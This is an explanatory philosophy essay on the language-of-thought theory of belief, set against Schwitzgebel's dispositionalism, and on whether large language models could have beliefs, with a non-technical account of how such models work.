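# The Language-of-Thought Account of Belief and Whether Language Models Have Beliefs

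## What the language-of-thought account says about belief

The language-of-thought account of belief is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what it takes to believe something. On this theory, someone who believes that whales are mammals has a sentence-like mental representation that means whales are mammals, and that representation affects her reasoning and actions in a characteristic way. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) gave the theory its classic form, and Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum have recently defended it. On rival theories, most explicitly Eric Schwitzgebel's, to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and reason in certain ways, regardless of internal structure. The dispute was originally about people and animals, but it now also applies to large language models, which can produce fluent statements whether or not they believe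 them.

The idea of a mental language is much older than computers. William of Ockham developed it systematically around 1323. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the idea faded from discussion in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and became prominent again with Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* in 1975.

"Belief" has a wide sense in this literature. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines it as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. This includes religious conviction as well as the belief that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, and it does not imply that the believer is unsure. People can also believe something without thinking about it. A belief at the front of someone's mind is "occurrent", and one that she holds while asleep or busy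 with something else is "standing".

Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general pattern as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else might doubt, fear or believe it. The attitude and the proposition vary independently, so a theory of belief has to explain both what makes a state a belief rather than a hope or a doubt, and what makes it a belief that P rather than that Q.

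### Three separable claims

The account combines three claims, and the arguments for one of them often do nothing for the others.

Representationalism about belief holds that to believe that P is to stand in a certain relation to an internal representation whose content is P. When Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, Kai's memory stores a representation of that fact. Days later, a video about molluscs activates the representation, and Kai mentions the fact in conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept most of this picture. Representationalism doesn't specify the format of the representation, and some representationalists think that beliefs are more like maps than like sentences. Fred Dretske started with a simpler kind of representation, in which an internal system has the function of entering a certain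 state only when P is true. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down toward oxygen-poor water, and Dretske counted this as representation, though not yet as belief.

Computationalism is the claim that thinking consists of operations that act on internal symbols or states according to their form. The model is Alan Turing's abstract machine of 1936, which writes and erases symbols by following fixed mechanical rules. A symbol's form is whatever physical feature, such as its shape, lets the machine tell it from other symbols. Computationalism attracted Fodor because it offered an answer to the old puzzle of how a physical object can be rational. Logicians had shown how to write rules of inference that mention only the shapes of formulas but lead from true premises to true conclusions. A machine can follow such rules, so a purely physical process can handle symbols in ways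 that fit their meanings, without an inner interpreter to read them.

A well-known objection is that if only form drives the process, meaning seems to have no effect on what anybody thinks or does. This is hard to accept, because where I walk surely depends on whether my intention concerns the grocery store or the post office. Fodor worked hard on this problem, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many regard his treatment as problematic. Ned Block, Tyler Burge and others prefer to say that some mental computations are sensitive to meaning as well as form.

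Functionalism concerns something else, namely what makes a mental state the kind of state it is. The functionalist answer is its causal role, not its material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the idea with a deliberately crude theory of pain: pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause distress, a desire to be rid of it, and wincing or moaning. In humans some type of nerve activity may fill that role. In a Martian something made of silicon might fill it, and the Martian would then be in pain too. For belief, the role usually includes the following typical causes and effects:

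- Attending to a red shirt in good light causes the belief that the shirt is red.
- Believing Q, and believing that if Q then P, tends on reflection to cause the belief that P.
- Believing that an action would bring about something one wants tends to cause an intention to do it.
- Believing that P tends to cause one to assert P, when conditions favour sincerity.

None of the three claims implies the others. Fodor's *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* distinguishes two of them, a representational theory of mind and a computational one. Gilbert Harman and Wilfrid Sellars accepted something like a structured mental language without committing to the view that thinking is Turing-style computation, and Ockham could not have formulated that view. Conversely, the cognitive scientists Randy Gallistel and Adam King argue for computation over symbols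 in animal navigation and similar capacities, but do not extend the claim to human belief and desire.

Functionalism and representationalism are also distinct. Daniel Dennett accepts functionalism without positing stored sentences. A representationalist, in turn, may doubt that causal role is enough, because, as Ruth Millikan and others have pointed out, what a state represents may depend on what evolution or learning selected it to do. Two states with the same present causal role could then differ in content. *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) notes that people sometimes conflate computationalism with functionalism. A causal role need not be computational; even an immaterial soul could in principle have states that fill the role of pain. And someone could hold that all thinking is computation while insisting that no computational state is a belief unless its owner is conscious.

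Together, the three make up computationalist representationalist functionalism, the view that belief is a causal-role relation to an internal representation on which computations operate. The language-of-thought account adds that the representation is sentence-like, with discrete parts that combine by rules. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, call their version a "psychofunctional, representational theory of belief". They take the sentence-like format as a working assumption and note that a representationalist could reject it.

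### Fodor's formula and the belief box

Fodor's proposal fits into one line. Let B be the relation that a believer has to a mental sentence. Then:

*X believes that P if and only if there is a mental representation S such that X stands in relation B to S, and S means that P.*

Replacing B with a different relation, D, gives a definition of desiring that P. The relation determines which attitude it is, and the meaning of S determines what the attitude is about, so the two questions about belief have separate answers. B is a functional relation, which means that S serves as a premise in inference, combines with desires to produce action, and so on. Fodor left the details to scientific psychology. He also took thinking to be computation, so on his view B is a computational relation, defined by the operations the system is set to perform on S.

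The second thesis is that thinking is a causal sequence of occurrences of mental representations, in which, for instance, the occurrence of two premises causes the occurrence of a conclusion. Many philosophers, including Frege and Russell, had held that propositions have parts, and Fodor insisted that mental states do too. When someone intends to do both P and Q, the sentence in her head contains, as a physical part, a sentence of the same type she would have if she intended only P.

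Philosophers usually picture relation B as a "belief box", an idea that Stephen Schiffer introduced in 1981 and Fodor developed. To believe that P is to have a sentence meaning P in one's belief box, and to want P is to have the same sentence in one's desire box. The boxes are placeholders for functional roles that psychology has yet to describe in full, not places in the brain.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the box metaphor has misled people, and they return to its original purpose. Anyone who can believe that P can also deny it, hope for it or want it. This is to be expected if all the attitudes draw on one stock of representations and differ only in what the mind does with a given representation. It would be an odd coincidence if each attitude had its own separate stock. The boxes therefore mark the difference between having a representation and taking a particular attitude to it.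 They imply nothing about how memory works, including whether all of a person's beliefs sit together in one orderly store. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people keep beliefs in many separate fragments, which can contradict one another.

The formula needs one restriction. Before reading this sentence, you presumably believed, in some sense, that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but it is implausible that your mind already contained a representation of that. Fodor limited the formula to what he called core cases, where the attitude is an actual episode in a mental process and has effects there. The belief about elephants is tacit and has no effects until the question comes up. The account is therefore more a hypothesis about the states that have effects in mental processes than a definition of the everyday word "belief", and a critic can fairly reply that it leaves out much of what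 people ordinarily call belief.

### One inference, step by step

Suppose a mind holds two mental sentences in the belief role. Capitals mark mental representations, and X is a mental name for an animal in view.

1. TIGERS ARE STRIPED
2. X IS A TIGER

Suppose too that the mind conforms to this rule: given one sentence of the form *F*S ARE *G* and another of the form *a* IS A *F*, with the same symbol in both *F* positions, add the sentence *a* IS *G*. The first sentence fits the first form, with TIGER as *F* and STRIPED as *G*. The second fits the second form, with X as *a* and TIGER as *F*. The two *F* symbols match in shape, so the mind adds X IS STRIPED and gives it the belief role as well.

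No step depended on what TIGER refers to. If BLICK replaced TIGER and DAXY replaced STRIPED throughout, the same operations would produce X IS DAXY. Yet as long as the first sentence means that all tigers are striped, the rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A tiger born without stripes would make the premise false, but the rule would still be valid. The conclusion concerns the right animal and the right property because X and STRIPED reappear in it unchanged. The theoretical arguments concern how far human thought has this recombinable character, which philosophers call systematicity.

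The same sentence can also serve as a hope. When a zoo visitor hopes that the animal behind the bush is a tiger, X IS A TIGER occurs in her mind with the same form it would have as a belief, but if she is sane, she does not go on to conclude that the animal is striped. The rule therefore has to operate on sentences that have the belief role. A sentence's form determines which inferences are available, and its role determines whether the system draws them in earnest. If X IS STRIPED does become one of her beliefs, it can combine with her other states to produce action. For example, if she wants a photograph of something striped, she raises the camera.

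The rule need not appear in the mind as a further sentence. Dennett reported that the designer of a chess program said of a rival program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the rival's moves, though nothing in that program's code amounted to such a sentence. Dennett took this as a problem for Fodor. Fodor replied by distinguishing representations from the rules for handling them. The program explicitly represents positions on the board, and a tendency to bring out the queen can be built into the way it processes them. This reply works for rules, but Fodor thereby concedes that an observer can truly and helpfully say "it thinks that P" where no representation of P exists. Superficial accounts start from such cases.

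The example also leaves unexplained what makes TIGER mean tigers. *Representation in classical computational theories* describes the same kind of inference, with P and "if P then Q" as the stored symbols, and observes that manipulating formal symbols is not yet reasoning about anything. Defenders of the account commonly reply that the causal relations among the symbols parallel the logical relations among the corresponding beliefs. The chapter argues that this parallel with everyday belief is the wrong basis for calling the symbols representations at all.

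### Common sense or psychology

Functionalists agree that belief is a causal role but disagree about how to specify that role. Common-sense (or "analytic") functionalism takes it from platitudes that every competent speaker would accept, while psychofunctionalism takes it from the laws that scientific psychology discovers.

David Lewis, building on Frank Ramsey, gave a method for making the difference exact. One writes a theory of the mind as a single long sentence, replaces each mental term with a variable, and says that there are states which fit. For the toy theory of pain, the result is roughly that there are states *x*, *y*, *z* and *w* such that bodily injury tends to cause *x*, and *x* tends to cause *y*, *z*, *w* and wincing or moaning. No mental word remains, and pain is whatever takes the place of *x*. Both kinds of functionalist can use this method, but they apply it to different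 theories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism sets out a standard objection to each choice. Block worried that platitudes are too undemanding, because a system with no mind, such as the economy of Bolivia, might satisfy them. The laws of human psychology may be too demanding, since a creature that shares our broad causal patterns but not the fine detail would then not share our mental states. Block called this chauvinism. Some psychofunctionalists accept the consequence and hold that only psychologically similar creatures should count as being in the same state. Another worry is that if the laws of psychology stray far enough from what everyone means by "belief", the psychofunctionalist may no longer be describing belief.

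Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are psychofunctionalists, and they admit that psychofunctionalism long had embarrassingly few laws to offer. The only one philosophers seemed to cite was the practical syllogism, by which someone who wants an end and believes that an action will achieve it tends to act. They blame this on the leading psychofunctionalists, who read cognitive psychology but overlooked social psychology, where experimenters had studied for decades how beliefs change. Whether belief is defined by platitudes or by psychological laws matters a great deal for a language model, because it might satisfy the platitudes and break the laws.

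### Deep and superficial accounts

The other main division is over whether belief depends on deeper facts about an entity or only on superficial ones. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defines superficialism about a property as the view that superficial facts about an entity entirely determine whether it has that property. Superficial facts are some class of readily observed facts, in contrast with deeper, less obvious ones. "Determine" here means more than that belief and certain dispositions always occur together. A follower of Fodor could agree that they do, because the stored sentence produces the dispositions, whereas the superficialist holds that believing consists in having the dispositions.

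He uses a robot cat as an illustration. A superficialist about cats would count it as a cat if it looked and acted enough like one. Another superficialist might place the surface at the internal organs, and would then reject the robot but accept a copy of a cat with accurate organs, whatever its DNA or ancestry. A deep theorist would require the right DNA or ancestry. Superficialists about belief likewise differ over where the surface lies.

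Fodor's account is deep because it holds that, at least in the core cases, a creature has no belief without a mental sentence in the right computational role, however it behaves. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account is also deep, and they are willing to say that everyday talk of belief is superficial while belief itself is not. For Dennett, a system believes that P if an observer can capture a pattern in its behaviour by treating it as rational and attributing that belief to it. For Donald Davidson, a believer is a being whose behaviour an interpreter could, in principle, understand as speech expressing beliefs and desires. Schwitzgebel counts Dennett and Davidson as fellow superficialists, and remarks that on such views a figure of solid balsa wood would believe whatever a person believes if, impossibly, it always acted and reacted as that person does.

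Schwitzgebel's own version of the surface is broader. It includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise or inner speech, and dispositions to enter other mental states, as when drawing a conclusion, but it excludes neural states and low-level architecture. On this view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to recoil on seeing them, and to think a little less of a friend's taste for wearing them. Because this surface includes experience, a machine with no consciousness could at best be an in-between case of a believer. For such machines he offers a substitute notion, belief*, which includes all the same dispositions except those to have conscious experiences.

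A functionalist can be on either side of this line, since Dennett and Fodor can both call belief a functional state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a dispositional theory is, with some qualifications, a limiting case of functionalism that defines belief by its effects and leaves out its causes. Psychofunctionalism is deep for a different reason, namely that it takes experiments to find out what belief's functional role is.

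### What a language model is made of

Older writing on belief used thermostats and chess computers as examples of artificial systems, and generally attributed beliefs to them only on a strongly dispositional view. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that language models might qualify as having beliefs under a wider range of theories if their capacity to represent is complex enough.

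A large language model is a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit's level of activity depends on the activity of the units that feed into it, multiplied by the strengths of the connections. The model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. Software then selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this process many times to produce a long answer.

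The connection strengths are the model's weights. In the first and largest phase of training, an automatic procedure goes through an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from the weights and the text it is processing, so they change with the text. Each of the network's many successive layers produces a long list of them for each token.

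The text a model processes is its context. It includes the user's words, the model's earlier output, any supplied documents, and, in many current systems, working notes the model writes before it answers. A fact in an answer can therefore come from the weights, if training left a trace of it there, or from the context, if somebody has just stated it. The weights are the same after a conversation as before it. Products that seem to remember earlier conversations commonly save text and insert it into a later context.

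After the first phase of training, a model will continue any kind of text, including a conspiracy theorist's essay as readily as an encyclopedia article. Developers then train it further, on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers, until it responds as a helpful assistant with a fairly consistent manner. This later training changes the weights again and affects how the assistant talks about itself. When the assistant says "I believe that Paris is the capital of France", the words "I believe" may therefore come from the later training, and the claim about Paris from the first phase.

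A superficialist judges belief by the pattern of responses that all this machinery supports. A defender of the language-of-thought account has to find a representation in the machinery, and the candidates are the weights, the activations and the context. The weights persist between conversations, much as standing beliefs persist through sleep, but they do nothing until there is a text to process. Activations are more like occurrent thoughts, and disappear when the computation ends. The context contains sentences in ordinary languages such as English or Chinese, but a sentence can appear there without anyone believing it.

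## Theoretical arguments that beliefs are structured representations

Superficialists can accept that minds contain representations. Schwitzgebel, in *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), thinks it very plausible that activity in the primary visual cortex represents geometrical features of what a person sees. He denies only that believing something consists in having a representation of it. Most of the arguments against him come from Fodor, and have been collected and extended by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. Each is meant to show that representations explain a familiar fact about belief, while dispositions merely restate it.

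Even if all the arguments worked, only a few would require beliefs to have the structure of sentences, as the language-of-thought account claims. Several would work equally well if beliefs were like maps or patterns of activity in a network. This matters for language models because they might have representations without having mental sentences.

### Causation

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions. Salt is soluble because it will dissolve if someone puts it in water. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, calls the event that sets off a disposition its trigger and the result its manifestation. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge, for example, tends to go to the fridge when she wants a beer.

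Most dispositions also seem to have something underneath them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a glass vase is fragile in virtue of its irregular atomic structure, which philosophers call the "base" of its fragility. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum build a dilemma on this:

1. Beliefs cause actions and further beliefs.
2. A disposition causes nothing by itself. It needs a triggering event and a base that does the causal work.
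3. The base of a belief is either neural or psychological.
4. If it is neural, beliefs could not cause behaviour in reliable, predictable ways, because no brain area or type of brain state corresponds to a given belief.
5. If it is psychological, the only candidates on offer are mental representations.
6. So mental representations do the causal work of belief.

Premise 4 rests on the idea that two people who believe that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey probably differ in the details of their brains. A neural description of that belief would then be an enormous list of alternatives joined by "or", and no useful law would cover them all.

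Schwitzgebel accepts that beliefs serve as premises in inference, which is a causal process. He therefore cannot avoid the argument by denying that beliefs cause anything, though other superficialists could.

A better reply appeals to the ordinary use of "because". "The window broke because glass is fragile" is true and informative, though it mentions only a disposition, and "she went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it" could be the same kind of explanation. This reply fits Schwitzgebel's position well. He compares beliefs to personality traits such as extraversion, which consist in patterns of action and reaction whatever produces them, and he takes no side on how dispositions relate to their manifestations.

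Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that dispositional explanations have some value. Knowing that glass is fragile, for example, helps us understand why nobody builds cars out of it. But they deny that such explanations describe a causal mechanism. Barack Obama's conscientiousness may explain why he has no credit card debt, but it isn't a particular item in his head that interacts with other items to move his hand.

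For simple actions, I don't think the everyday explanation needs a mechanism any more than the one about the window does. Combinations of beliefs are harder to explain without one, because what a belief causes depends on the person's other mental states, whereas a hard enough blow will break any fragile glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Gene, who believes it is going to rain but leaves without an umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. A dispositionalist can build this into the disposition by saying that Gene would take an umbrella if he wanted to stay dry. But this produces a long list of interactions between mental states without explaining why they interact in those ways.

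The dilemma has its own weaknesses. Its neural half would count against too many kinds of states. Glass, ice and eggshells each break because of a different underlying structure, yet "fragile" still supports good predictions about all of them. If variety in the physical base deprived a state of its causal powers, mental representations would lose theirs too if, as functionalists think, the same mental sentence can take different physical forms in different heads. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can answer that psychology has found laws about representations, but their argument would then depend much more on those laws than on any general point about dispositions.

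The dilemma also leaves out some possible bases for the dispositions. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, rejects behaviourism, but he shows that even a behaviourist could define mental states by Lewis's method if the definition may refer to the causal bases of behavioural dispositions. Such a definition requires only that some state underlies the dispositions, whatever its nature. The base could also be psychological without being a representation that P. For instance, it might be a detailed model of the kitchen that implies "there is beer in the fridge" along with thousands of other things.

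Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, describes a difficulty of this sort, which he calls the Problem of Causal Specification. He believes that his daughter is at school today, that she is at JFK Elementary, and that Kate (his daughter) is in Ms. Salinas's class. If he drives to the school to pick her up, the problem is to say which of these representations caused him to go. He takes this to show that representationalists have mistaken an oversimplified picture of the mind for the mind itself. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments can settle which beliefs a person stores, because people should generally confirm a stored belief faster than one they have to infer.

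Each side also argues that the other may already hold its view. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a dispositionalist who gives representations the causal role is really a representationalist. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, makes a similar argument against representationalists. If they say that a system stores the relevant representation whenever it has the right dispositions, they are dispositionalists using misleading language. If they commit to a specific architecture, they are making a risky empirical bet.

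Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum still disagree with Schwitzgebel about what follows if representations best explain the laws of belief. They hold that beliefs would then be representations. Schwitzgebel can accept the explanation and reject that conclusion. But in 2016 he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if science identified the structure that people have when they believe something. By 2022 he thought that such a discovery would weaken his argument but perhaps not destroy it.

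### Opacity

Hesperus is an old name for the evening star and Phosphorus for the morning star. Both are the planet Venus. Belief is "opaque" in the sense that swapping one name for the other can turn a true report of what someone believes into a false one. The argument from opacity runs as follows:

1. An astronomer can believe that Hesperus is a planet without believing that Phosphorus is a planet.
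2. Since there is only one object, her belief must depend on how she thinks of it as well as on which object it is.
3. If she has two mental names, HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS, and doesn't know that they name the same thing, this is what we should expect.
4. Dispositionalists can point out that she behaves differently with respect to "the two stars", but this difference is a consequence of opacity and doesn't explain it.
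5. So opacity is evidence that beliefs are representations.

The explanation in terms of mental names relies on the same kind of rules as the inference about tigers. These rules operate on the form of symbols, so they can't combine a sentence containing HESPERUS with one containing PHOSPHORUS, because the symbols don't match. If the astronomer then learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus, one new mental sentence lets her combine everything she believed under one name with everything she believed under the other, and many of her expectations change at once. A bare list of dispositions doesn't explain why they change together.

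According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, Schwitzgebel treats such cases as in-between ones, in which the person sort of has the belief and sort of lacks it. This is plausible for Schwitzgebel's own example of Joe, who knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer. It is hard to say whether Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. The astronomer's case seems much clearer, because she plainly has one belief and lacks the other. A dispositionalist would do better to say that the two beliefs have different profiles, since only one involves looking for a planet in the evening sky. That distinguishes the beliefs, but we would still need a psychological explanation of how someone can have one profile without the other.

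Representationalists face this problem too. If HESPERUS IS A PLANET and PHOSPHORUS IS A PLANET mean the same thing, Fodor's formula implies that anyone who believes one believes the other. To avoid this, a representationalist has to say either that the two sentences differ in meaning or that our reports of belief depend on the mental symbol as well as its meaning.

Opacity supports the view that beliefs involve representations of some kind, but these need not be sentences. A map that mistakenly shows the same village twice, under two names, could also lead someone to believe something about the village under one name but not the other.

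### Truth

Beliefs and sentences can be true or false, but a disposition such as the solubility of salt cannot. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that representationalism explains why beliefs can be true or false, while dispositionalism has to stipulate it.

Robert Stalnaker's version of dispositionalism derives a belief's truth conditions from the conditions in which actions succeed, rather than stipulating them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which examines whether AI systems can have beliefs and desires, names Stalnaker as an influential defender of a dispositionalism that doesn't appeal to conscious experience. Roughly, he held that to believe that P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P, and one's other beliefs, were true. For example, going to the fridge satisfies the desire for a beer only if the fridge contains beer, so the belief behind the trip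 is true in just those circumstances.

Stalnaker's account deals best with truth, but it has special difficulty with opacity. An action that succeeds if Hesperus is a planet also succeeds if Phosphorus is, because these are the same circumstance.

The representationalist explanation of truth is also incomplete. A mental sentence can be true only if its symbols stand for something, so the explanation must also cover how symbols get their meaning. Since representationalists and their opponents both need an account of content, this argument gives representationalism little advantage. It gives even less support to the view that the representations are sentences, because maps can misrepresent too.

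### Shared content

The belief-box picture provides one argument for representations. People can doubt or hope the same things they believe, as one would expect if these attitudes use the same representations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that dispositionalism is consistent with this pattern but doesn't explain it.

Schwitzgebel (2012) intends the account in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* to cover every attitude, including desire, fear and hope, as well as attitudes toward people and things, such as loving Tim or hating jazz. He can therefore describe one dispositional profile for believing that P and another for hoping that P. This shows that dispositionalism can define the attitudes, but it doesn't explain why someone who can hold one of these attitudes toward P can also hold the other.

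A more serious objection is that the pattern may come from how we describe minds. Paul Churchland and Robert Matthews have compared propositions to numbers. We can use the number 20 to describe a temperature, a weight and a distance, but that doesn't mean a room at 20 degrees and a 20-kilogram suitcase have a part in common. If "that it will rain" locates a mental state on a scale as a number does, the same clause can describe many attitudes even if they share no component in the head. I think this weakens the argument a good deal, though the comparison doesn't explain how a hope turns into a belief when someone learns that what they hoped for is true.

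Fodor also drew a parallel between belief and speech. Vendler's condition, which he named after the philosopher Zeno Vendler, is that anything one can say one can also believe, and vice versa. This match would be natural if beliefs were sentence-like and speech expressed them. The condition concerns types of belief, so a particular person may still be unable to put one of her own biases into words.

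Unlike the other arguments so far, this one favours sentences over maps. It is hard to test, however, because a belief that no sentence could express would be hard to describe. Possible examples include a baker's sense of how dough should feel, or a belief that the furniture is arranged *like this*, but a representationalist can reply either that these aren't beliefs or that "like this" expresses them. Another possible explanation for the match between beliefs and sentences is that public language has shaped people's beliefs, since adults learn much of what they believe from other people's sentences. This explanation applies even more obviously to language models, which learn from text.

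### Systematicity and productivity

Apart from Vendler's condition, these arguments require little internal structure. A system could satisfy them with an internal state that has the content P, plays the right causal role and is distinct from other ways of representing the same facts. *AI Wellbeing* considers theories of belief in order of how much internal structure they require, from dispositionalism to representationalism, and concludes that almost all of them suggest that language agents (AI systems built around a language model) can have beliefs. Arguments from how thoughts recombine require more structure.

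1. Someone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can generally also think that the mouse sees the tiger.
2. If thoughts consist of reusable parts such as TIGER, SEES and MOUSE, which combine by general rules, then the capacity for one thought brings the capacity for the other.
3. If thoughts have no parts, the two capacities are independent, and we should expect to find minds with only one of them.
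4. So thoughts, including beliefs, probably have reusable parts.

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn compared a mind without systematicity to a traveller who learned a language from a phrasebook. She can ask where the station is but cannot rearrange the words to say anything new.

Productivity is the capacity to think an unlimited number of new thoughts. Presumably nobody has ever told you that the mouse that the tiger saw yesterday was hiding behind a piano, but you can easily think it. A finite brain can't store every possible thought, but it can store a finite vocabulary and rules that can apply to their own results. The argument is weakest in its claim that the capacity is unlimited. People die after a finite number of thoughts and lose track of very long ones, so a critic can call the unlimited capacity an idealization. Systematicity avoids this objection because it concerns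 pairs of thoughts that people really can have.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask what the constituents of a disposition could be. They expect Schwitzgebel to reply that his theory was never meant to explain these features of thought, and they think that reply is fair as far as it goes. But something has to explain them, and if thinking already uses structured representations, it would be strange for beliefs to be anything else. A superficialist can still accept that the structures exist and deny that they are beliefs. The representationalist's best response is that the parts that let thoughts recombine also make possible inferences like the one about striped tigers, and that a readiness to combine in inference is as good a candidate as any for an essential feature of belief. Experiments on card sorting, word priming and unconscious inference bear on whether human minds work this way.

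Systematicity alone supports structured representations, but not specifically sentence-like ones, because maps also have reusable parts. Anyone who can draw the school north of the church can draw the church north of the school. The case for sentence-like representations depends on thoughts with logical structure. It is hard to see how an ordinary map could show that the church is *not* in the village, that *every* village has a church, or that *if* the bridge is closed, the school is too.

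### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma for neural networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn turned systematicity against neural networks in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Connectionists were then proposing such networks as an alternative to the picture of the mind as a manipulator of symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that no such alternative was available:

1. Minds are systematic as a matter of course, and a theory of cognitive architecture has to explain why.
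2. A network either has representations with reusable parts, and processes that respond to the arrangement of those parts, or it does not.
3. If it does not, it could have the capacity for one thought and lack the capacity for the rearranged one. Any systematicity would be an accident of wiring or training.
4. If it does, it merely implements a symbol system, as transistors implement a word processor. The symbols explain the systematicity, and the network explains only how physical units can carry the symbols.
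5. So networks provide no explanation of systematicity that competes with the language of thought.

Simple designs show why a network might fail. If one unit stands for the whole thought that the tiger sees the mouse, the network might not have another for the thought that the mouse sees the tiger. If there are instead separate units for TIGER, SEES and MOUSE, all active together, both thoughts produce the same activity, and the network can't represent who sees whom. Adding units for TIGER-AS-SEER and TIGER-AS-SEEN would distinguish the thoughts, but these units have nothing in common except the label we give them, so a network could again have one without the other. To solve the problem properly, the network needs a representation of tigers that stays the same in both roles and a separate way to track the role. Fodor and Pylyshyn would call the result a symbol system.

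Connectionists can train a network to represent both that the tiger sees the mouse and that the mouse sees the tiger. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that the same architecture could have learned only one of these thoughts, whereas minds are generally systematic. But their own theory has a similar gap, as Kenneth Aizawa has argued. A symbol system could have a rule that allows only TIGER before SEES and only MOUSE after it. Its representations would have parts and a grammar, but it still wouldn't be systematic. Defenders of the language of thought therefore have to assume that mental grammar uses broad categories, such as "any animal can go here". Evolution or learning may have produced such a grammar, but either could also have made a network systematic. So although systematicity needs an explanation, the argument doesn't show that only symbols can explain it.

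The other half of the dilemma depends on what counts as having parts. For Fodor, the parts are physical, so TIGER must be present whenever someone thinks about a tiger. Paul Smolensky and others replied with vector methods, which combine lists of numbers so that a network can use or recover the parts even though no separate piece of the result corresponds to each one. Fodor denied that such parts could explain systematicity, arguing that constituents that aren't there can't cause anything. Defenders of the methods reply that the whole vector is the cause and its structure determines its effects. If they are right, a network can have structured representations without implementing a traditional symbol system.

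The dilemma in the 1988 paper is an argument against connectionism as a *rival* to the language of thought. It doesn't show that neural networks can't think, though people sometimes cite the paper as proof of that. A network that implements a symbol system has mental sentences, and on Fodor's account it can have beliefs if those sentences also play the right causal role. So if a language model is systematic across a wide range of unfamiliar cases, Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning gives some support to the hypothesis that it has structured representations. Familiar cases are much weaker evidence, since the training text may have described both the tiger seeing the mouse and the mouse seeing the tiger, and the model might have learned each separately.

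## Judgments about cases and the argument for a superficial account

Representationalists argue from two facts about thinking, its opacity and systematicity, to the best explanation of those facts. Schwitzgebel's main arguments for dispositionalism start from how people use the word "belief". He considers when people would say that someone believes something, and why they would want to know. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think such judgments are a poor guide to what belief is, so much of the dispute is about how far to trust those judgments.

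### Liberal dispositionalism

Schwitzgebel defines belief in terms of stereotypes. The stereotype for believing that P is the cluster of dispositions that people would regard as characteristic of someone who believes that P. To believe that P is to match the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter. People need not have thought about the stereotype in advance. Probably nobody has ever listed the marks of a nerdish love of squid, but anyone can suggest a few, such as prominently displayed pictures of squid and strong feelings about how squid compare with octopuses.

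Schwitzgebel calls his version "liberal" because it gives equal weight to behavioural dispositions, "phenomenal" ones (to have conscious experiences) and "cognitive" ones (to enter other mental states). Earlier superficialists tended to focus more narrowly, behaviourists on outward behaviour and intellectualists on what a person would sincerely endorse. Schwitzgebel objects to intellectualism partly because it is too flattering, since it would let a man who treats women as stupid take comfort in the egalitarian principles he recites to himself.

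The definition looks circular because it includes cognitive dispositions, which involve further beliefs and intentions. Schwitzgebel answers with Lewis's method of replacing mental terms with variables. Each variable stands for a cognitive state in a network, and the network as a whole gets its content from its connections to behaviour and experience.

The dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will normally warn other skaters, but he might keep quiet because he would enjoy watching them fall in. His silence doesn't count against his believing it. Such excuses must have some limit, or we could credit anybody with any belief. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, suggests rejecting an excuse if accepting it would make the generalization useless. He offers this only as a rough rule, and it leaves a lot to judgment.

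The comparison with personality traits gives the account much of its appeal, because it is natural to say that anyone with all of an extravert's tendencies would be just as extraverted. Some attitudes even seem to lie on the border between beliefs and traits. A man who believes he is God's gift to women expects them to welcome his advances and explains away every rebuff. He may never say the words to himself, and if he is an atheist he can't believe them literally. It would be odd to think he has a mental sentence with that meaning, available for inference.

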